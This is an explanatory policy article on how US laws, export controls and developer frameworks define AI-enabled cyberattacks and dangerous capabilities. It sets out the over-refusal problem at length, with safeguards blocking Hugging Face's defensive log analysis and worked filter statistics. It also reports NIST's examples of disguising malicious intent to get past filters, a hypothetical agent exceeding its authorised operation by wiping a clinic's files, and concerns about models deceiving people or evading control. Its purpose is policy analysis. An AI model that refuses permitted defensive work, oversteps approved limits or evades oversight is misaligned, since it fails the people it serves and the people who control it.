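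Just Security describes a month-long operation, beginning in December 2025, in which attackers used Claude against several Mexican government agencies and extracted large amounts of data. Humans evidently directed the operation, so the wording on oversight in Connecticut's definition might exclude it. A similar operation by an unsupervised agent is plausible and would test that definition.

The word "and" may also exclude an attack that knocks a public website offline by flooding it with traffic. The attacker never gets into the system, so there may be no unauthorised access. The CFAA avoids this problem with a separate offence of intentionally causing damage by sending code or commands, which doesn't require access. Connecticut's lawyers could argue that a million requests a minute is access beyond what the site's owner has authorised.

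Adding "confidentiality" to the definition would cover copying data, and adding a clause on damage without access would cover flooding a system with traffic. The first change could make even minor snooping a cyberattack, but under these laws the risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm is also enormous.

Connecticut's definition has little effect for now because it applies to only one section of a long act. That section sets duties concerning employees of frontier developers who report dangers, and the maximum civil penalty is $1,000 per violation. But other states copy definitions, and disclose.io recommends Connecticut's to them for its treatment of permission. A legislature that wants the permission test should copy the first half of the definition and rewrite the second.

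### What does "offensive" add?

People use "offensive" for a purpose, a technique or a type of work. In October 2025, Dartmouth's Institute for Security, Technology and Society convened thirty experts to discuss private companies' part in "offensive cyber" for the US government. It defined the term broadly enough to include developing tools as well as gaining access and producing effects. Under that definition, a programmer who writes an exploit and never runs it is doing offensive work. "Offensive cyberattack" would then be an odd phrase, because "offensive" also covers work that isn't an attack.

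If "offensive" refers to purpose, the word narrows the ban and gives attackers an excuse. The contractor who deletes the hospital's stolen files will say the operation was defensive, and so will a government that disables an enemy's network before an expected strike. The law of war rules out this argument by counting defensive acts of violence as attacks. According to CCDCOE, the view that an attack requires a motive to cause harm isn't widely supported.

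The August memorandum lets companies continue "other lawful defensive cyber operations" but doesn't define "defensive". A statute that already covers only acts done without the owner's permission doesn't need to distinguish offensive from defensive operations, since a hospital testing its own network is already outside the definition. If lawmakers are worried about exploits that nobody has used yet, they can explicitly mention making or supplying tools and decide separately whether to restrict it.

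### When a government orders the hack

If a definition depends on the owner's permission, every police or intelligence operation that breaks into a computer is a cyberattack unless the law makes an exception. Governments had mostly conducted these operations themselves or through contractors working in secret, but in August 2026 the White House set up an open programme for vetted American companies to carry them out.

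The companies will work under the control of the Justice and Homeland Security departments to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. Each department supplies a director, and the directors must approve every operation in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. A company that discovers an operation has gone beyond what the directors approved must stop and notify the government.

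The memorandum uses "authorisation" in two senses. It authorises companies to conduct surveillance operations, which it defines as access "without authorization from the owner or operator". The government's approval doesn't make that access authorised in the *Van Buren* sense. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that these are still acts that hacking law would ordinarily punish.

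The companies instead depend on an exemption in the CFAA for lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. No court has squarely decided whether this exemption protects a private company working for the agency. Close supervision should help the companies' case, which is presumably why the memorandum requires it. But the exemption applies only to the CFAA, and the memorandum doesn't address state hacking laws or the laws of the country where the server is. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (2026) asks whether participants will have any protection from prosecution abroad.

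In mid-October the government was still preparing to staff the programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the government hadn't resolved how to pay or protect the companies. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) doubts that executives at companies able to act at scale will accept such ill-defined legal risks.

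Just Security notes that nothing in the memorandum excludes operations by AI agents. It also reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight AI-industry companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their technology on classified systems. In June, the press reported that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. A flat ban on frontier developers allowing offensive cyberattacks would seem to forbid that work, which the executive branch is seeking.

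SB 53 and Connecticut's act deal with this by excluding lawful activity of the federal government from catastrophic risk. Michigan's bill has no such exclusion. The exclusion is sensible but limited, because whether an activity is "lawful" depends on all the unsettled questions about the companies' legal position. It also covers only the federal government, whereas the CFAA's exemption extends to state and local police. If Connecticut's own police used a model to disable a gang's server, the exclusion wouldn't apply.

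Cases in which an agent exceeds its authorization are even harder to classify. Suppose the Justice Department approves an operation to disable the gang's server, and the company's agent does so but also wipes a clinic's files on the same machine within the same few seconds. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its limits is, by definition, operating outside government supervision. Disabling the server would then be lawful federal activity, but wiping the files might be an ordinary cyberattack by a private company.

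Foreign governments may not accept the American classification either. Under the memorandum, officials assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly directed by one unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Cooper and Chertoff think this assumption may be aimed at groups that hack for a state while hiding the connection. If an American company disrupted a group that the Chinese or Russian government secretly controls, US officials could therefore consider the operation law enforcement while the other government considered it a cyberattack by the United States.

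## How can a rule spare defenders and security researchers?

A court can usually tell a security test from a break-in by reading the contract between the tester and the client. A company that runs an AI model has to decide within seconds whether to answer a request, often with only its text to go on. If a hired tester and a thief both ask for a working exploit for the same mail server, the company can't tell from the text which of them has permission.

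*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives examples in Appendix E of how attackers can disguise their intent. One might present a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up passwords, as ordinary business outreach. Another might pose as a programmer looking for flaws to fix, or ask for several pieces of code that do harm only in combination. NIST concludes that developers may be unable to refuse all such requests without also refusing some harmless ones.

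Exploits are harder to handle than some other dangerous subjects because defenders need them too, to learn whether a flaw is serious and to check that a repair worked. By contrast, the same guidance lists biological tasks with very limited legitimate uses, such as spreading a harmful agent over a wide area. A developer can refuse those tasks without blocking much legitimate work.

### What does a filter do when attackers are rare?

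Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people each send a model one security request, and that 100 of them are attackers. A filter blocks 95% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else.

| Invented example | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate users | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The filter classifies 95% of each group correctly, yet over 98% of the people it blocks are legitimate. It would have to wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate users, while still catching 95% of attackers, for attackers to make up even half of the people blocked. The result also depends heavily on how common attackers are. With 5,000 attackers among the 100,000 users, the same filter would block 4,750 attackers and 4,750 legitimate users.

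Blocked attackers can also try again. If each reworded request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, about half of the attackers will have an answer after 14 more attempts. Developers can look for repeated attempts by monitoring accounts over time, but NIST warns that they will have much the same trouble telling attackers from researchers. For example, a professional tester who requests exploits all day may look more suspicious than a thief who needs only one.

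In the first example, the filter blocks about 53 legitimate users for every attacker it stops. That is a good trade if the attacker would otherwise have shut down a hospital and the legitimate users lose ten minutes each, but a bad one if the attacker switches to another model or one of the 53 is in the middle of an emergency.

That emergency happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after an AI agent broke into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the passwords and keys in the log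 inside the company.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, responded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, argued that restrictions at best delay determined attackers and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage. Hugging Face, however, wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

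Hugging Face's conclusion fits the evidence better. GLM-5.2 could interpret a log of a past attack, but this doesn't show that it could find new flaws in a well-defended network as well as the best American models could. If it couldn't, the safeguards on those models may still have held some attackers back. But the advice does little for a small hospital, which is unlikely to have the hardware or staff to run a large model itself.

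### The export controls on "intrusion software"

Governments have already tried to restrict hacking tools without hurting defenders, and the first attempt went badly. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France took the matter to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 at the time) that agrees on which military and dual-use goods should need an export licence. The group can't bind its members (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*), so each state applies the agreed lists through its own law.

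In December 2013, the members adopted a definition of "intrusion software" with two conditions. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. It must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. The definition excluded a few kinds of product, including debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes in code.

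The members controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They didn't control intrusion software itself, presumably because an infected laptop would then have needed a licence to cross a border. The definition covered what software does but left out the owner's permission, which separates a tester from a spy.

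#### What the American proposal would have caught

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to put the controls into American law. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015) would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused a licence for any product that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. BIS acknowledged that the rule covered products for testing networks. It also said it didn't know what the impact would be, so it asked the public and received 264 comments.

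Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, went through the wording and listed ordinary defensive work that it would control. Bratus (2015) included:

- Malware sandboxes, which are sealed environments where defenders run captured malicious programs to study them. Their whole purpose is to communicate with intrusion software.
- Training courses and competitions in which people break into deliberately weak programs.
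- Tools that produce proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate a flaw harmlessly, typically by making Windows open its calculator.
- Software for delivering rescue tools, such as one from Cisco that recovered victims' files by exploiting a flaw in the ransomware that had locked them.

Companies had similar complaints. Google (2015) expected to need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of export licences because its staff in different countries discussed flaws by email, in bug-tracking systems and sometimes in person. Under American export law, telling a foreign national about a flaw can count as an export even inside the United States. This worried Bratus because many of his graduate students were foreign.

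BIS had tried to reassure researchers before these comments came in. When it announced the proposal, its director, Randy Wheeler, said on a conference call that the rule would control developing an exploit but not finding and studying a vulnerability (Threatpost). Early complaints then led BIS to publish 32 answers to frequently asked questions, which prompted further objections, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) also said that the controls did not restrict exploit research. Bratus, who commented on BIS's answers, argued that studying a flaw and developing an exploit can't be separated in practice. Software makers prioritize flaws that attackers can reliably exploit despite existing protections, so a researcher has to show that an exploit works. A detailed explanation of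 an unknown flaw also gives someone what they need to exploit it.

The American version caused some of the problems. According to EFF (2015), a digital rights group, the British rules implementing the same text did not affect vulnerability reporting. BIS had also removed exemptions for commercially available software and offered none for research. But Bratus traced the problem with sandboxes and training courses to the Wassenaar wording, so a more careful American rule wouldn't have fixed everything.

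The American proposal never took effect, but the controls in other countries had already discouraged some legitimate research. Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of the November 2015 Pwn2Own, a contest at a conference in Japan where researchers demonstrate new exploits, citing the difficulty of getting licences in time. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* adds that the company had reportedly spent more than $1 million researching the changes.

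#### The repairs of 2017 and 2021

In 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, told the industry that the United States would not implement the controls and would try to change them. American negotiators failed that December but succeeded a year later. The members replaced software designed to "operate" or "communicate with" intrusion software with software designed for its "command and control", a phrase that fits the software used to control spyware better than it fits a researcher's sandbox. They also exempted updates that a system's owner has authorised and technical knowledge that people share to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident.

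Katie Moussouris, a researcher who advised the American delegation, told CyberScoop that people doing such work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence. Hinck was more cautious because the broad definition of intrusion software remained, and the new exemptions didn't clearly protect legitimate tools used for other purposes.

The United States published its own rule in October 2021. The law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021) notes that the rule defines vulnerability disclosure as working on a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. The rule also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets exporters send the controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, rules out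 the exception if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's or operator's permission. The clause covers harm to confidentiality, which Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack omits.

| Export from the United States | 2015 proposal | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished instructions for exploiting a French company's product, sent to that company so that it can fix the flaw | Licence needed | No licence |
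| Software that generates exploits for security tests, sold to a private hospital in France | Licence needed | No licence |
| The same software, sold to a private security firm in China | Licence needed | Licence usually needed, except for reporting a flaw or responding to an incident |
| The same software, sold to a French buyer who the seller has reason to know will use it without permission | Licence needed | Licence needed |

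The current rule separates the four cases fairly sensibly by considering the recipient, the purpose and the owner's permission, but it is complex. Wiley calls the exception broad, whereas DLA Piper (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2021) thinks it depends so much on the facts of each sale that it will help only a narrow set of exporters. BIS has published a flowchart longer than one page for applying it (*License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart*). A large company can pay a lawyer to follow the rule, while a researcher working alone may decide not to send the file.

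The repair was also slow, with the American rule taking effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original definition, and BIS revising it again that May (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*). An AI law that required developers to block any output capable of defeating a computer's protections would repeat the mistake of 2013. It could include the later exemptions from the start, but it would still need a way to apply them, because a model provider often has only a customer's email address, whereas an exporter usually knows who its customer is.

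### Germany's law on hacking tools

Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a computer program whose purpose is to commit that offence. Security professionals objected that a program has no purpose of its own, since an intruder can use the same password cracker as an administrator checking whether staff have chosen weak passwords. Some German developers took their tools offline or moved them abroad.

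The managing director of a security company and a computer science professor were among those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because, properly interpreted, the law didn't threaten their work. It held that section 202c covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it intending to commit these offences and that intention is outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or advertising. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. This resembles the "designed or marketed for use" test in the Flipside case.

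The court also dealt with testers who obtain programs that criminals wrote to commit crimes. A tester who uses such a program on a client's network with the client's consent is not preparing an offence, because access with permission is not an offence.

On this reading, section 202c would probably not cover a general-purpose model, however good it is at writing exploits, but would probably cover a model that a gang had modified to break into networks and advertised on a criminal forum. The harder case is an ordinary model that writes an exploit for a stranger. A criminal court can infer the stranger's intention months later from messages and payments, but the company has to decide when the request arrives. The court's interpretation therefore protects the hospital's tester from prosecution but does not make the company's filter any more likely to let the tester's request through.

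### Does a law about catastrophes tighten everyday filters?

The American state laws on frontier AI regulate developers, not testers, and concern disasters, such as a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An ordinary security test of a hospital's mail server would do far less harm than that. But disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, argued in August 2026 that the laws could make a model less likely to help with such a test. The table breaks down the argument in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

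| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A large developer must publish a safety framework | State laws |
| The framework must cover catastrophic cyberattacks | The state laws that mention cyberattacks |
| The developer has to reduce that risk, so it adds safeguards to its models | State laws |
| The safeguards also block legitimate work, because the requests look the same | NIST's draft guidance, which is voluntary |
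| The developer makes its safeguards stricter than it would have without the law | Inference |

A developer can't filter requests by the size of a disaster that hasn't happened, so its filters can't apply the threshold of 50 casualties. It can only filter requests for skills that might lead to such a disaster, and ordinary exploits require many of the same skills.

disclose.io labels the last step as an inference and concedes that developers were refusing offensive requests before anyone drafted these laws. Its claim is that the laws give developers a reason never to loosen their filters. That is plausible, since a developer can face bad publicity or an investigation if its model helps with a serious attack, but no penalty under these laws for turning a tester away. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that promises strict filters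 may have to revise its framework before it can relax them.

But the inference isn't based on any measurement. Hugging Face's experience doesn't provide one, because SB 53 had already been in force for six months and the providers might have blocked the same requests without it. A better test would be to send models a fixed set of requests from authorised security work before and after the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Even then, refusals could rise simply because the models had become more capable.

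### Four remedies and their drawbacks

The simplest remedy is to make lack of permission part of the definition, as Connecticut did with "cyberattack". Developers then don't have to plan for authorised tests as a risk, which removes one legal reason for refusing testers. The change adds only a few words to the law. However, it doesn't tell the developer who has permission, and a thief can forge a letter from the hospital. It also isn't obvious how the definition would apply to a request for an exploit that names no target.

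A safe harbour would address the developer's conduct more directly. disclose.io proposes a sentence stating that nothing in the act requires developers to "restrict, refuse or monitor" good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. It answers the objection that no act requires this anyway by saying that a company's lawyers could cite the sentence when an auditor asks why the company answers such requests. That may well help, but disclose.io itself describes a safe harbour as a clause forbidding developers to treat an authorised test as misuse. The proposed sentence is weaker because a cautious company could still block everyone.

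The stronger clause has a worse problem with impostors. Attackers would quickly learn to claim to be researchers, and a developer that turned away someone who made that claim could be breaking the law if it were true. The word "monitor" is also a problem, because monitoring how people use a model is one of the few ways to discover that a supposed researcher is lying. Legislators could instead protect a developer that makes reasonable checks on a user and is deceived. They would then have to define a reasonable check, or leave companies to guess and probably refuse access.

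Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) where the conduct was good-faith security research. When it announced the policy, the department warned that someone who finds flaws in a system to extort its owner doesn't qualify. Claiming to be a researcher is therefore not enough, and prosecutors can weigh that claim against evidence that a filter never has.

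Nobody can rely on the policy in court because, as disclose.io points out, its text expressly creates no enforceable right. The department can change it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. A separate federal exemption lets researchers get around digital locks on copyrighted software, but it comes up for renewal every three years and is no defence under the CFAA. Both measures protect researchers from legal action, but neither helps a tester get an answer from a model when a filter has blocked the request.

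Verified access comes closest to sparing defenders and security researchers. The developer checks who a user is and what work they do, then gives them capabilities that it withholds from others. NIST suggests giving verified organisations a powerful model first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have it. It also warns that organisations are slow to install patches and that many old systems can no longer receive them, so a head start of a few weeks may not achieve much.

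Vetting would greatly reduce the number of wrongly blocked users in the invented example above. Suppose that 80% of the legitimate users pass and skip the filter, but so do two of the 100 attackers. The filter then wrongly blocks 999 people instead of 4,995, and still stops about 93 attackers instead of 95. But the two attackers who passed can use the model's full abilities, and they are likely to be among the more capable ones, since they deceived the vetting team or stole an account. Verified users therefore still need some monitoring.

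The 999 people are unlikely to be a random sample of the security profession. A bank or a large security company can easily prove what it does, while an independent researcher may have no employer, client or official letter to show. disclose.io wants developers to publish what "vetted" means so that such people can qualify. A record of flaws that software makers have confirmed would be one fair criterion, although it would exclude beginners. Vetting also has to happen in advance, because a hospital that applies for access during an attack needs an answer within minutes, which leaves the developer little time to check that the applicant is really the hospital.

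Developers could also check that a user controls the system being tested, instead of checking who the user is, for example by asking them to place a code on the server. This check would suit tests of live networks and wouldn't favour institutions. It would work much less well for exploits, because an attacker could install the hospital's mail software at home, prove control of that copy and use the resulting exploit against the hospital.

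## When is a model's capability dangerous enough to regulate?

A developer that gives vetted testers abilities it withholds from everyone else has already decided that those abilities are dangerous. A legislature that wants to make such decisions can regulate a capability (what a model can do), a risk (the chance that severe harm will follow) or a harm that has already happened. Road traffic law does all three. It requires speed limiters that restrict how fast a lorry can go, bans overtaking on a blind bend even if the road turns out to be empty, and punishes dangerous driving more severely when it kills somebody.

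Suppose a company trains a model that can break into hospital networks unaided.

| Target of the law | What an official must show | Earliest time to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can break into realistic test networks | During training, once there is a version to test |
| Risk | The capability, who would have access to it, how often safeguards would fail and how much damage would follow | Before release, but only as an estimate |
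| Harm | An attack happened, the damage was large enough and the model contributed to it | After the attack |

Capability is easier to prove early than risk or harm, but a law based on capability alone treats a model kept inside a company the same as one anyone can download. Risk is closest to what worries legislators, but it is hard to prove because it depends on how people will use the model. Harm can be proved only after it happens, which is too late to protect the first hospital attacked.

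### From "serious risk" to "imminent" risk

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, defined the models it covered partly by capability. They were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters and "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, such as automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, and so did one that could easily be modified to reach that level of performance.

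Ignoring safeguards makes sense in a capability test, because users can get around them and anyone who steals the model can remove them. But the order's reporting duties also depended on a compute threshold, which was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed criteria. The department had not finished them when Trump revoked the order, so no company had to argue about what counted as a "high" level of performance.

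SB 53's test is catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed acts, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

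The words "single incident" could exclude a great deal of harm. If a criminal group's agent extorted $2 million from each of 1,000 hospitals over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might count 1,000 incidents, each far below the threshold. SB 53 also doesn't specify how probable a harm must be for the risk to be "material." This vagueness is tolerable in a disclosure law, where the definition mainly determines what developers must assess and write about, but it would matter much more in a law that banned models. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended act follows California's approach instead.

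Anthropic has proposed two different tests for blocking a model. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company wanted governments to be able to stop models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was narrower. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter summary of Politico's report, describes a power to block a release only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. A federal judge would decide whether to block the release.

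The word "imminent" could make the power to block a release useless for models that anyone can download. Suppose government testers find in March that an unreleased model can shut down hospital networks, and its developer plans to publish it in April. The developer can argue then that no attack is imminent, because no attacker has the model. By May an attack may well be imminent, but blocking the release is pointless because thousands of people have copies. A judge could avoid this result by following federal courts that have read a hazardous waste law to mean that a danger can be imminent if the threat exists now, even if the harm would come later.

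Supporters of the draft could reply that stopping a company from selling its main product is drastic and should require strong proof. That is a good reason to involve a judge and demand convincing evidence, but a weaker reason to require "imminent" harm, since "imminent" refers to when the harm will come, not how certain it is.

### Would the superintelligence ban outlaw today's models?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies much more heavily on capability. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power.

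The first definition depends on which humans a court compares the model with, since a model can outperform an average adult at contract law and still do worse than a good lawyer. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, used a broader definition in their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. If the comparison is with an average adult, the leading models of 2026 arguably already meet that broader definition.

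The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these characteristics and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

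Del Schlangen argues in Reason that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice an earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen concedes that people could debate whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, cover both reckless and intentional violations.

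Casar had said in September that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he looked forward to the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. That doesn't answer Schlangen's complaint, which is about the leading models. A better reply would be that the sponsors intend to cover those models. They want to pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department has staff and clear rules, so their list naturally describes what such systems can do.

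This reply explains the pause better than the ban on precursors. After the pause, companies could apply to the department for a charter to build advanced AI, but a model with any of the six traits would apparently still be illegal. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Developers may be able to remove some of what a model knows about weapons. Removing the ability to speed up AI research is much harder, because that research consists mostly of writing software and designing experiments, and customers pay for models that can do both. The capacity to deceive is even broader, since any model that can write a con man's dialogue for a novel arguably has it.

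Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but argues that a permanent ban by the United States alone goes too far. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which, according to *Reason*, mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

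### How do developers define dangerous hacking ability?

SB 53 leaves large developers to choose their own thresholds, so the most detailed definitions of dangerous hacking ability are in their safety frameworks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the wording its members used in January 2026. Most thresholds describe either the ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or the ability to carry out a whole attack without human help.

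| Developer | Threshold, in brief | Words left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, beyond what public research and tools allow | "Material" help |
| Anthropic | Greatly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | "Significantly" |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | "Sufficient", "severe" |
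| Meta, first of three | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | "Best-practice-protected" |
| Microsoft, "High" | Helps a person of low to medium skill with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | "Meaningful" help |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automates whole operations against fairly well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | "Reasonably hardened" |
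| OpenAI, "Critical" | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | "Many", "novel" |

The frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft cover cyberattacks by people who use a model as a tool. This makes them broader than California's wording on cyberattacks, though a developer can narrow its framework at any time. The frameworks contain little about highly skilled attackers such as intelligence services. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such attackers may gain less from AI at first, but acknowledges that they may be the most able to do great harm.

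Later in 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. Such a finding would have quite different consequences under the laws and proposals above.

| Test | Would a model at OpenAI's Critical level meet it? |
|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Almost certainly, whatever its safeguards |
| SB 53's catastrophic risk | Probably, unless good safeguards make the risk immaterial |
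| Anthropic's October draft | Only if a judge also found the harm imminent |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably, through the trait about hacking |

SB 53 doesn't prohibit a developer from releasing a model, even if the model poses a catastrophic risk. The developer must keep the commitments it wrote into its framework for models at that level of risk.

### What can test results prove?

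Developers decide whether a model has reached a threshold by giving it hacking puzzles, called capture-the-flag exercises, or by testing it in a simulated network, called a cyber range. They may test it before adding safeguards to find out the most it can do, and again afterwards to see how much the safeguards prevent.

A model that breaks into a simulated hospital has some ability to attack networks, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a simulated network may have no defenders, so the same attack could fail in a real hospital whose staff were watching. A model may also solve a published puzzle because the answer was in its training data. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. Developers' results are difficult to compare because they use different tools. A law that depends on test results would need to specify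 the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed, and someone would have to keep replacing tests that every new model passes.

Most thresholds also require a comparison with what an attacker could do without the model. Researchers can measure this in a controlled trial, in which some people have the model and others have only existing resources, such as a search engine. Suppose each group has 100 novices, and 10 people with a search engine break into a test network, compared with 15 people with the model. This difference of five percentage points could easily be luck, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group.

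The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. If a third group used an older model that anybody can download and 14 succeeded, the new model would add only one point. Amazon's threshold involves this sort of comparison because it mentions other publicly available tools, and SB 53 similarly excludes dangers from information that people can find elsewhere. The comparison is fair to a company whose model changes little, but the overall danger can still grow. If five new models each added four points to their predecessor's result, novices' success rate would rise from 10% to 30% without any single release making a large difference.

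A trial can measure how much a model improves novices' success rate, but estimating the resulting risk also requires guesses about criminals and hospitals. Suppose a properly sized trial confirms the five-point improvement, and that 200 novices a year would use the model against hospitals. About ten more break-ins would succeed each year. If one break-in in 1,000 kills more than 50 people, the model adds about a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe. If the figure is one in 100, it adds about 10%. A judge might well call 10% a material risk but hesitate over 1%.

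The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends combining several tests and sources of evidence. This is sensible scientific advice, but it does not give a regulator a definite point at which a company has crossed the threshold. The forum says it is unclear which combination of evidence is enough.

### The dispute over OpenAI's own wording

A company can also accept that its model has reached a threshold but dispute what that requires. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group said the framework required models at that level to have safeguards against the model itself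 misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release.

OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

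Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out the relevant autonomy because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

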